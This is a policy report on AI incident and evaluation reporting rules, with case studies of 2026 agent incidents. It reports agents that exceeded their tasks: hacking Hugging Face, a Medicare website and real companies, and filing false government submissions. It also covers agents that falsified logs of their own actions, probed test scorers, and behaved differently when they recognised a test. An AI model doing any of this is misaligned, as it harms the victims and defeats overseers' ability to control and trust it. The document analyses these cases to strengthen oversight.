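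Protecting reports can also make it harder for people harmed by an AI system to prove what happened. They usually know much less about the system than its developer does, and a candid report might be their best evidence. The House bill limits this problem by letting them prove the facts from another source. That seems better than protecting a company from liability for the incident itself, which would give developers less reason to prevent incidents.

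Investigators can check an incident report only if they have another source of evidence. The reporting provisions in California and Illinois do not require developers to preserve the logs of an incident. If a company routinely deletes its logs after 30 days, nearly all the evidence of what the agent did may be lost even if the report arrives on time. The federal guidance recommends collecting and keeping evidence, but companies do not have to follow it. A duty to preserve logs from the moment a company suspects an incident would leak nothing to competitors, because the logs could stay inside the company until an investigator or a court asked for them.

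### What the public learns

California and Illinois exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Officials may still send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Neither state's reporting provisions require officials to warn people or companies affected by an incident.

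The exemptions help keep attackers from learning how a model got past a monitor before the developer fixes the weakness. They may also encourage companies to report more detail than the law requires.

Confidentiality does less to protect trade secrets, because a state report doesn't have to contain any. A date and a few plain sentences would rarely show a competitor how to build a model, though they might reveal that a model had acquired a new ability, and they would embarrass the company. For many reports, secrecy after the problem is fixed would mainly protect the developer's reputation. A rule that released the short statement once the danger had passed, but kept any technical details secret, would give the public more information at little extra risk.

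The public may have to rely on annual summaries. California's emergency office must produce them from 1 January 2027, New York's financial regulator from 2028 and the Illinois agency from 2029. The summaries go to each state's governor and the legislature or its leaders, and contain anonymised, aggregated information about incidents that officials have reviewed. An incident in Illinois in January 2027 might not appear in a summary for almost two years, by which time the developer may have retired the model.

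Annual figures could show whether incidents are becoming more common, provided the definition and the rate of reporting stay the same. They are much less useful to a hospital deciding whether to stop using a particular model. Aggregation also works badly when there are few reports. Only a few companies train models this large, and most categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophe. If a state received one report in a year, the office handling it would have to choose between a summary too vague to learn from and one that identified the company to anyone who followed the news.

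## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the time it took to report them

State summaries of AI incidents do not begin until 2027, so the public learned of the best-known cases of 2026 from the companies involved, the Australian government and the press. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, and another OpenAI agent got into an Australian health statistics website. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a test. Anthropic models sent visa applications and a false murder tip to real government websites.

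The delay in such cases has two parts. Detection delay is the time a developer takes to notice what its agent did, and notification delay is the time it then takes to tell the people affected or the authorities. In the two cases where both are roughly known, detection took longer. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Australian breach and at least 29 more to report it. Anthropic took more than two months to notice the false tip, then told the police within about two weeks. Most reporting deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident, so they can shorten only the notification delay.

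### What the agents did

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a hacking test in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. The test's makers had included some impossible tasks by mistake, and agents that received them began looking for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the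 company did not intend to release.

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the Australian case at length. In June the company asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and got into non-public parts of a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records. The company's review also found activity on the websites of three other Australian public bodies, though some of that material was already public.

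Gemini's break-ins happened in May during an exercise run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability. Irregular told the model to retrieve information from a fictional company, but a real company had the same name, and Irregular had left internet access on by mistake. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one run and used login details it found online in two others. According to Google, Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies were real.

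The Anthropic model that applied for visas was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. It filed 20 incomplete applications, and the department processed none of them. In July an Anthropic model also posed as someone who knew about an unsolved murder and sent a tip to the Philadelphia police. Wilson (2026) reported in *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* that the tip went to a spam folder.

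### The dates and the gaps between them

The table treats "late" in a month as the 21st onwards and gives the Medicare dates in Australian time.

| Episode | Occurrence | Detection by the developer | Notice to the affected party | Notice to government | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 8–13 July, after a lead-up from May | Unknown | Unknown | EU AI Office, date unknown | July, day unknown |
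| Medicare website | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | The same email | By 24 September |
| Gemini and three companies | May | Late July at the latest | Date unknown | Unknown | 18 September |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Unknown | 8 October | The same notice | 9 October |
| False police tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | White House, by 9 October | 9 October |

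These dates give the following gaps, in days:

| Episode | Detection delay | Notification delay | Occurrence to notice | Occurrence to publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | At most 23 |
| Medicare website | Up to 54 | At least 29 | 83 | Up to 97 |
| Gemini and three companies | Up to 91 | Unknown | Unknown | 110–140 |
| Visa applications in August | Unknown | Unknown | 38–68 | 39–69 |
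| False police tip | 65–74 | 7–16 | 81 | 83 |

The Medicare dates are the most reliable, because Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but may have noticed it earlier, which would make the detection delay shorter and the notification delay longer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) puts the total delay at 84 days, because it counts from 18 June, the US date when the agent got in.

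The dates for the visa applications come mostly from a State Department official cited in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The official did not say when Anthropic noticed the applications. The May application went unreported for 130 to 160 days before the department heard about it.

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack fairly quickly, but it could have caught the problem sooner. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) traces the activity that led to the attack back to May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The company has since begun monitoring its agents' actions, and the reasoning they write as they work, more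 closely.

### How much a deadline would have helped

If OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August, a 72-hour deadline like those in New York and Illinois would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI actually sent one. This would have shortened the total gap from 83 days to 57. California's 15-day deadline would have shortened it by only 14 days. Neither deadline would have affected the first 54 days, before OpenAI discovered the breach.

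A deadline would have helped even less in Philadelphia, because nearly all of the roughly two-month delay the police complained of passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward by four to 13 days out of 81, depending on when in late September the company noticed the tip. A 15-day deadline would have brought it forward by one day at most.

To shorten detection delay, a rule would have to require developers to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review billions of earlier agent runs. Without that review, it might never have found the breach, and a reporting deadline that runs from discovery would never have been triggered. Such a deadline also gives companies a small reason not to search their old logs. A better rule would also require developers to check any run that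 could reach the internet within, say, a week of the run ending, and to keep the logs in case they missed something. The checks would take computing power and staff time but would not leak anything to competitors.

Victims can't be relied on to notice an intrusion themselves. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models hacked during tests told the company they had not detected the activity, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

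How quickly an organisation responds to a notice also depends on who receives it. OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day and read the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. A phone call to the agency's security operations centre, which is staffed around the clock, would probably have saved a day or two. The state laws would not have helped, because they don't require a developer to tell the organisation its agent broke into.

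Google's delay was different. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified "relevant labs" in late July. Anthropic published its own cases, which involved the same problems at Irregular, on 30 July, and Google confirmed the Gemini cases 50 days later. A deadline for confidential reports would have required Google to tell a regulator in the meantime, but not to publish sooner.

### The companies' reasons and the replies

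OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation first so that it could give the Australian agencies a detailed account. In its apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company admitted that it should have handled its response better and shared preliminary findings sooner.

OpenAI's first report contained an error even after a month of investigation. On 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia by email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, the apology listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Waiting therefore gained little, and a short notice in August, marked as provisional, would have let Services Australia begin repairs up to four weeks sooner.

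Early reports contain mistakes, as the Hugging Face case shows. OpenAI later added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and clarified that some other incidents were separate. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that such changes do no harm if the company dates them and leaves the original claim on record. That seems right for public statements, but an agency deciding whether to shut a system down would also need to know how sure the company is of each claim.

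Australia's government was angry about both the breach and the delay in reporting it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, raised "extreme concern" with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and ordered a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, had met Altman earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had mishandled the incident (The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026)).

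The released messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to. In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a requirement that AI companies report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). It expects to introduce the legislation in 2027.

Google has explained much less. It said that it had told the three companies about the break-ins, that they caused no damage, and that it did not consider them a case of misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026). These points may explain why Google thought the incidents minor, but not why it stayed silent after Anthropic had published. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European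 Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, reports that Google told the public only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and because the organisations had asked it to. It gave less detail about each case for the same reason. It called the real-world impact minimal and said it had notified every agency involved.

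The Philadelphia authorities called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (One News Page, *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). The tip caused little trouble only because the police's filter marked it as spam. If a detective had read it, officers could have spent weeks on a false lead before Anthropic noticed. The State Department said the visa applications had not compromised its systems. The White House responded with its October order on incident reporting.

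### Whether the law required a report

Fischer and Presta claim that no breakout so far has clearly met the state definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four clauses require kinds of actual harm that no breakout is known to have caused, which leaves only the clause on models that deceive their developer.

The claim holds for three of the episodes. Gemini mistook real companies for fictional ones and stopped when it found out. The model in the Medicare case took actions OpenAI had not authorised, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests the model hid them. The false tip was deceptive, but it deceived the police, not Anthropic.

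The Hugging Face incident is a much closer case. METR found that the agents did extensive research on how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions. In roughly 7% of the records METR evaluated, agents succeeded in places, on a small scale. The exemption for tests meant to produce deception probably wouldn't apply, because ExploitGym measures hacking ability.

OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, not its safety monitoring, and that such small deceptions did not show a materially greater catastrophic risk. A regulator could answer that agents did show such a risk when they falsified their records while attacking a real company. The claim is therefore accurate because it says "clearly", but the Hugging Face attack may well have been reportable in California. Reports there are confidential, so the public can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed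 one.

The voluntary federal definition of a control incident fits most of the episodes better. The Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach and the visa applications all involved significant actions that nobody had told the agents to take. The police tip probably qualifies too. The Gemini episode is harder to classify, because Irregular had told the model to break into a company and it targeted the wrong one.

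European law is unclear even about the most serious of these cases. The Hugging Face attack caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious damage to property, so it arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said the term includes cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. On the Commission's reading, the Medicare and Gemini break-ins might also count if they were serious enough, but the visa applications and the police tip probably would not.

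OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European AI Office. The Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta, who cite a Euronews article of 14 October. They do not say what the Office found lacking, and they mentioned no outcome when they wrote on 30 November.

The investigation could discourage other developers from reporting incidents if the Act did not cover the attack, because the Office would be faulting a report that OpenAI had no legal duty to make. If the Act did cover it, the case would show companies how much detail their reports need.

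### What outsiders learned from the published reports

METR's investigation gave outsiders far more information than a company statement could. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents and about 1,300 complete records of agents' reasoning and actions. When they complained in a draft that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

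This access let METR work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face and how they had organised themselves, which nobody could have learned from the attack itself. The findings also showed other developers that agents running side by side may find one another and cooperate in ways their developer never approved. But METR had so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

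OpenAI also set the dates that METR could examine and could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the work. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also acknowledged that, in some editorial decisions, it considered the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders in.

The investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so METR didn't check when OpenAI first noticed the attack or whether the company could have stopped it sooner. A regulator would need these facts to judge whether a report was late, but outsiders still depend on OpenAI's account for them.

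Rivals learned little about how to build a better model. OpenAI removed some figures as trade secrets and limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company had more than 100. The published report does reveal that OpenAI had an unusually persistent internal model and ran tens of thousands of agents in these tests. A competitor could use this to judge what OpenAI was working on, but not to copy the model.

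Attackers may have learned somewhat more. METR names the kind of shared software the agents used to communicate and explains how some of them falsified their records. Someone with capable agents could try the same things, and the news also shows that hundreds of agents can sustain an attack for days. But developers can use the same details to check their own test environments, and they are the people most likely to have this kind of setup, so publishing the details was probably worth the risk.

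Anthropic's report leaked much less because it described four general types of behaviour and named no organisation. But the report alone would have been little help in checking whether the impact really was minimal. Reporters could check only because the State Department and the Philadelphia police spoke about their own cases. Anthropic had told the police on 7 October that it planned to publish a report (CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026)). An affected party that is free to speak can therefore correct a vague or self-serving report, if the developer has told it what happened.

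## Reports on evaluation results and unreleased models

People outside the company can often check a developer's account of an incident, but they usually can't check its account of an internal test. An overseer therefore has to judge the test result from the developer's report or get access to the model and test it again. Current laws require developers to publish a summary of test results when they release a model. For unreleased models, a few officials receive confidential summaries.

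### What an evaluation report contains

A useful evaluation report covers the task, the model version, how hard testers tried to draw out the ability, the score, and the active safeguards. A change in any of these can change what the result means.

If a developer reports that its model failed to break into a simulated company network, the result applies only to the version tested and the help it received, such as tools, instructions or extra training on similar tasks. Developers call this help elicitation, and an attacker may put far more work into it than a tester who has only a week.

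The number of attempts also matters. A model with a chance *p* of succeeding at each independent attempt has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will probably fail a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50. If a model fails all 20 of its attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Testers would need about 300 straight failures to bring that limit down to 1%.

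A score measured with safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer could get from the model. An overseer worried about stolen weights needs the score measured without them, because a thief could remove the safeguards.

To check a claim, an overseer needs the exact model version, the number of attempts, the elicitation methods, the scoring rule and a random sample of transcripts (records of what the model did). Transcripts can show that an automated scorer marked a near-success as a failure. The overseer should choose the sample, since a developer could pick flattering cases. The model's architecture and most of its training data add little to this check, so a developer can usually keep them private.

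A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability needs especially good evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, reports in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that some experts want more transparency for such claims than for others. Outsiders need the detail to judge the claim, and if it is true, the report exposes less information that could be dangerous.

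### Public reports at release

*California SB 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use, but these details don't help anyone check a safety claim.

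Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how involved outside evaluators were. But they don't have to publish the number of attempts, the elicitation methods or any transcripts. New York's amended RAISE Act (text on the State Senate website) will require the same reports from 1 January 2027.

Developers in both states may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later compare it with the public version, though neither law requires an official to do so.

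Some companies were already publishing more than the laws now require. Anthropic says its system cards, the long documents it releases with new models, cover capabilities, safety evaluations and risk assessments. A developer can use such a card as its transparency report. The quality of the public evidence therefore still depends mostly on what each company chooses to include.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to carry out California's law, concludes that the state needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported in September on a U.S. Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

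California requires a developer to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to a third party, and giving the model to an outside evaluator doesn't count. A company can therefore use a model internally for a year without publishing one.

### Confidential reports on internal use

California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. New York will have a similar rule, but the office receiving the summaries must agree to any other schedule. Both laws exempt the summaries from public-records requests and restrict which officials can read them.

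Neither law specifies what a summary must contain, so one company could send ten pages of test results while another sends a paragraph stating that it considers the risk low. The duty also covers only assessments the company has made. A developer that made none in a given quarter may have nothing to send, even though its published framework must explain how it assesses internal risks.

The delay can be long for a model that is changing quickly. If a model passes a dangerous-capability test on 5 January and the next summary is due on 31 March, officials may hear about it 12 weeks later. A test result alone is not a critical safety incident, so the incident deadlines don't apply. The FRONTIER Act would require similar periodic reports to the US Department of Commerce, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues.

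The European Union asks for much more detail about tests. Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a company gives the European AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report explains how the company ran and scored its evaluations and how it elicited the model's abilities. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must update the report for its most capable model at least every six months.

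Five samples can reveal a badly designed test but are too few to establish how often a model fails. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to go further by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The EU report must also describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither California's law nor the EU Code specifies what a company should disclose about such use. The EU report also comes with a product launch, so there may be no report for a model that never reaches the European market.

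### Government testing before release

An agency with access to the model can run its own tests instead of relying on the developer's score. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reported that month that OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models for review, and that the White House was pressing Meta to join them.

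The government finished the framework in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework tests whether a model can help with hacking and that companies can decline to take part. But declining may be risky, because the government had already cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claims that the administration regularly blocks releases based on unspecified criteria.

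Outsiders could not easily judge that claim, because the White House had not published the framework by September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. It is sensible for officials to keep the test questions secret, but harder to defend hiding what they test for and what result would delay a release. Developers can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen, and the public can't tell whether a model passed.

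Thirty days is enough for many automated hacking tests, but it may be too short for a study in which researchers train people to use a model and then watch them work in a laboratory. The review also takes place before a release, so a company that keeps a model for its own researchers may never have to submit it.

In September, the White House wanted a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The British institute, set up after an international summit in 2023, measures what advanced models can do and how people might misuse them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month.

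The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This concern is reasonable if a model can find flaws in software the US government uses, because each additional tester might learn of the flaws before anyone fixes them. But it would justify only a short head start for American testers.

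In October the administration reversed its position, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That report described the original request as going further, asking companies not to share models with the institute at all before release. Such a rule would have left Britain no chance to find problems before customers got the model.

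Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to unreleased versions of their safeguards. The testers found universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses, and the companies used these findings to strengthen the safeguards.

### Who should hear about a new capability

The main proposals for wider reporting differ most on who should receive the reports. One from June 2024 adapts coordinated disclosure to dual-use capabilities, those useful for both defence and attack. Developers and independent researchers would report these capabilities to a US government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would pass important reports to the agencies that could respond, giving them as much time as possible before the public found out.

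In the water-utility case, this would make someone responsible for warning the utilities. But it depends on a clear definition of a dangerous capability. If the definition is vague, cautious companies will overwhelm the office with reports and others will find reasons not to send any.

In October 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, called for developers to tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, even in a model still under development. Legislators and voters would then hear about it while they could still influence what the company did next. The notice wouldn't need to explain how the company built the model.

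A report of evaluation results for an unreleased model would show that its capabilities are possible, and rivals would probably gain the most from knowing this. Attackers couldn't use the model, but the report might lead them to try harder with the models they already had.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers give general information to the public and sensitive details to regulators and outside auditors. The proposal covers models that do work central to a developer's research and operations, including models that customers can also use. Developers would disclose how capable these models are, how they use them, what safeguards they apply and who is in charge. For example, they would report how long a model works without human direction and what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews. They would also report benchmark scores at each major update or every 90 days,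 whichever came sooner.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* focuses on automated AI research, in which models help build their successors. Under its proposal, a developer would file a confidential report with the federal government every quarter, and an extra one within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI bases the proposal on company reporting to investors, which also combines quarterly reports with rapid notices of major events.

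Suppose a developer discovers on a Thursday that the share of its research computing power used by unsupervised agents has risen from 20% to 45%, while the share of the agents' work that humans check has fallen from 30% to 5%. If these changes counted as material, a report would be due the following Wednesday. An examiner could check both figures against logs. It would be much harder to audit a claim like the fourfold average productivity gain that Anthropic reported among staff using its Mythos Preview model, so ARI treats developers' own estimates only as a supplement.

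| Proposal | Trigger | First recipient | What the public gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearinghouse | A dual-use capability | A government coordinator, then agencies that can respond | Information later, after time for defence |
| Kokotajlo and Ball | A major new capability | The public | A notice straight away |
| Charnock and colleagues | A major update, or 90 days for benchmark scores | Regulators and auditors for sensitive details | General summaries |
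| ARI | The end of a quarter, or a material change | The federal government | Summaries on safety and oversight, and a combined annual report |

Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about automated research but oppose legal mandates for most of it. They would limit compulsory public disclosure to topics such as risk management and the documents that describe how a model should behave. This avoids writing legal definitions for a fast-changing field. But a company with something alarming to hide would be the least likely to volunteer it, which is a good reason to make at least the confidential reports compulsory.

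ARI would also protect developers from penalties just for making a truthful disclosure and let them correct honest mistakes. This would reduce the disincentive to test, but a developer might still avoid a test if a bad result could delay its product, unless examiners could require the test or run it themselves, as ARI proposes.

### A biology threshold under three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's brief sorts the contents of a biological evaluation into information for the public, for trusted networks, and for the few parties responsible for managing the risk. It draws on discussions among the Forum's member companies, and following it is voluntary.

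Suppose a developer recruits 60 people with little training in biology. Half use an unreleased model to solve problems in a harmless laboratory procedure that stands in for a dangerous one, and half use only the internet. Fifteen of the 30 people with the model succeed, compared with five of the 30 without it. The developer had decided in advance that doubling the success rate would cross its threshold. Its testers also find a jailbreak that bypasses the model's biological safeguards.

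| Part of the report | Public | Trusted networks | Developer and selected government agencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Whether the model helps beginners with biology | The threat the test represents, in less detail if it is very severe | The full account of the threat |
| Method | A controlled trial, with participants' level of training | The detailed study design | Private test data |
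| Model | Possibly no name, because the model is unreleased | That a model has a weakness, without identifying it | The exact model |
| Result | The overall risk level, before and after safeguards | Detailed analysis of the two groups' results | The jailbreak and how it works |
| Elicitation | Perhaps the hours spent or the general approach | More detail on tools and extra training | The specific training data |

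The public might not get the figures for the two groups. The Forum normally recommends publishing how human participants performed, but it allows developers to publish little more than the overall level of risk once a model crosses a threshold. Readers would then know that the developer was worried but couldn't tell whether the trial was large enough to justify the worry.

Government agencies appear in both restricted tiers. An agency in a trusted network would get the detailed study but not necessarily the jailbreak, which developers share with government only "when appropriate". The brief does not say who decides when sharing is appropriate or set a deadline, so in practice the developer would decide. A law based on these tiers would need to name an agency and give it a right to the full report.

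The Forum's list of trusted parties includes researchers, other AI developers and key vendors. It doesn't mention companies that make DNA to order. Those companies would need a description of suspicious orders, but not the test data or the jailbreak.

The developer could share details of the jailbreak more widely once it had fixed the weakness, or after a set time such as 12 months. Neither condition makes it safe to publish details of the underlying ability, which has no patch.

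### What evaluation reports leak

Scores and test dates can reveal a developer's lead and release plans. Charnock and colleagues warn that even the relationship between an internal model and a public one could reveal a new training run well before the company announces it. News that a company had shifted much of its computing power to internal research could also push rivals to do the same.

Developers can reduce this leak by giving a regulator exact scores immediately and publishing them later, or by publishing only a range. A range makes trends harder to see. If the public categories were "below 50%" and "50% or more", a rise from 20% to 48% would be invisible, while a rise from 48% to 52% would look like a major change. A short delay harms verification less than a range does, as long as the regulator has the exact figures during it.

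Fist and colleagues think companies overstate how much rivals would learn. They argue most frontier developers in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical trends. OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in detail in 2020, and Google published detailed results in 2022 on how performance depends on computing power, data and design. Their argument is persuasive for common benchmarks, but less so for a breakthrough, which they accept may need protection.

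Elicitation methods are useful to rivals and attackers because a technique that gets the most out of a model in a test may also work outside the test. Many experts consulted by the Forum favoured publishing these methods, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in the public tier. As a compromise, a developer could publish the hours its testers spent and general principles, such as whether the model could use tools.

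But 500 hours of poor elicitation may reveal less of what a model can do than 50 hours of good elicitation. Outsiders who know only the number of hours can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or poor elicitation. An independent team with access to the model could try its own methods and publish whether it got a higher score, without revealing the methods. This would cost more than reading a report, and the public would have to trust the team.

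Some test questions are dangerous even without their answers. A question about changing a particular virus may reveal which virus and which change to think about. The Forum suggests publishing one example question from a benchmark with hazardous details, such as the name of the virus, removed. That shows the general style of the test, but a biologist may need the missing details to judge whether the question is realistic or whether the answer is already in a textbook. Experts could read the full test in a secure room and publish their judgement of its difficulty.

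Publishing even harmless questions can spoil a test, because developers may train later models on them. If the published answers include refusals, a model might learn to look safe on those questions alone. Similarly, a model with access to published details of its monitoring system may be better at evading it.

Keeping the questions private protects the test, but outsiders cannot check them for errors. Scores from different companies also become hard to compare, unless one evaluator runs the same private test on all their models. That evaluator has to send the questions to each model, and if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer's logs may record them. A contract or a secure computing environment can limit this risk.

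Test makers could also replace part of a private test each year and publish any harmless retired questions. Outsiders could then check the quality of the old questions without spoiling the new ones. Writing good replacements is expensive, and small differences in difficulty would make scores harder to compare from year to year.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a full and honest report can mislead if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is in a test. In the Gemini break-ins of May 2026, the model was more aggressive when it thought it was in a test, and it stopped once it determined that its targets were real. Test results would therefore have overstated what it would do to a real company.

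A model may also try to learn how testers score it, which seems to be the main reason OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Mills's sources described models that hid their reasoning in tests. None of these cases shows how often models adjust their behaviour to a test, but they make it unsafe to assume that models don't.

The effect on a score could be large. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10% of real tasks but never when it suspects it is being tested, and it suspects this in 90% of test runs. In 200 test runs, it would break the rules about twice, an apparent rate of 1%.

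If the report separated the runs, an overseer would see two violations in the 20 runs where the model suspected nothing. That matches the true rate of 10%, but with so few runs the rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 32%. A reliable estimate would need many more runs in which the model suspects nothing.

Charnock and colleagues say the results developers disclose should include scores for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. These scores help an overseer decide how much to trust the other results. But testers often detect evaluation awareness from the model's written reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

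A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens some results more than others. If a model completes a difficult hacking task, it has the ability, whether or not it knew about the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability or may have held back. Testers can look for hidden ability by training the model on similar tasks and checking whether its score suddenly jumps. A good record on honesty or obedience is harder to confirm, because the model may know what the testers want to see.

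More realistic tests would help, but publishing how testers disguised them could teach later models to recognise the disguise. Overseers could also compare test results with logs of the model's real work inside the company. The comparison would probably give better evidence of everyday behaviour than another staged test, but the logs would reveal far more about the company's research and would rarely include the most dangerous situations. Giving a government pre-release access doesn't solve the problem by itself, since a model may recognise the government's tests too.

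## The cryptographic weaknesses found by AI in 2026

Researchers who test an unreleased model may also learn something about the world outside the company. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were testing how well their models could attack cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. Both companies found weaknesses in methods that protect the internet and told the US government privately. The public learned of the weaknesses on 2 December, and learned on 5 December that the two companies had confirmed finding them. The public did not learn which methods the weaknesses affect.

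### Why a mathematical weakness takes years to fix

Public-key cryptography lets two computers set up a secret connection over an open network. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the most common methods, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone who could work out the primes from the product could read the messages. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different calculation using points on a curve.

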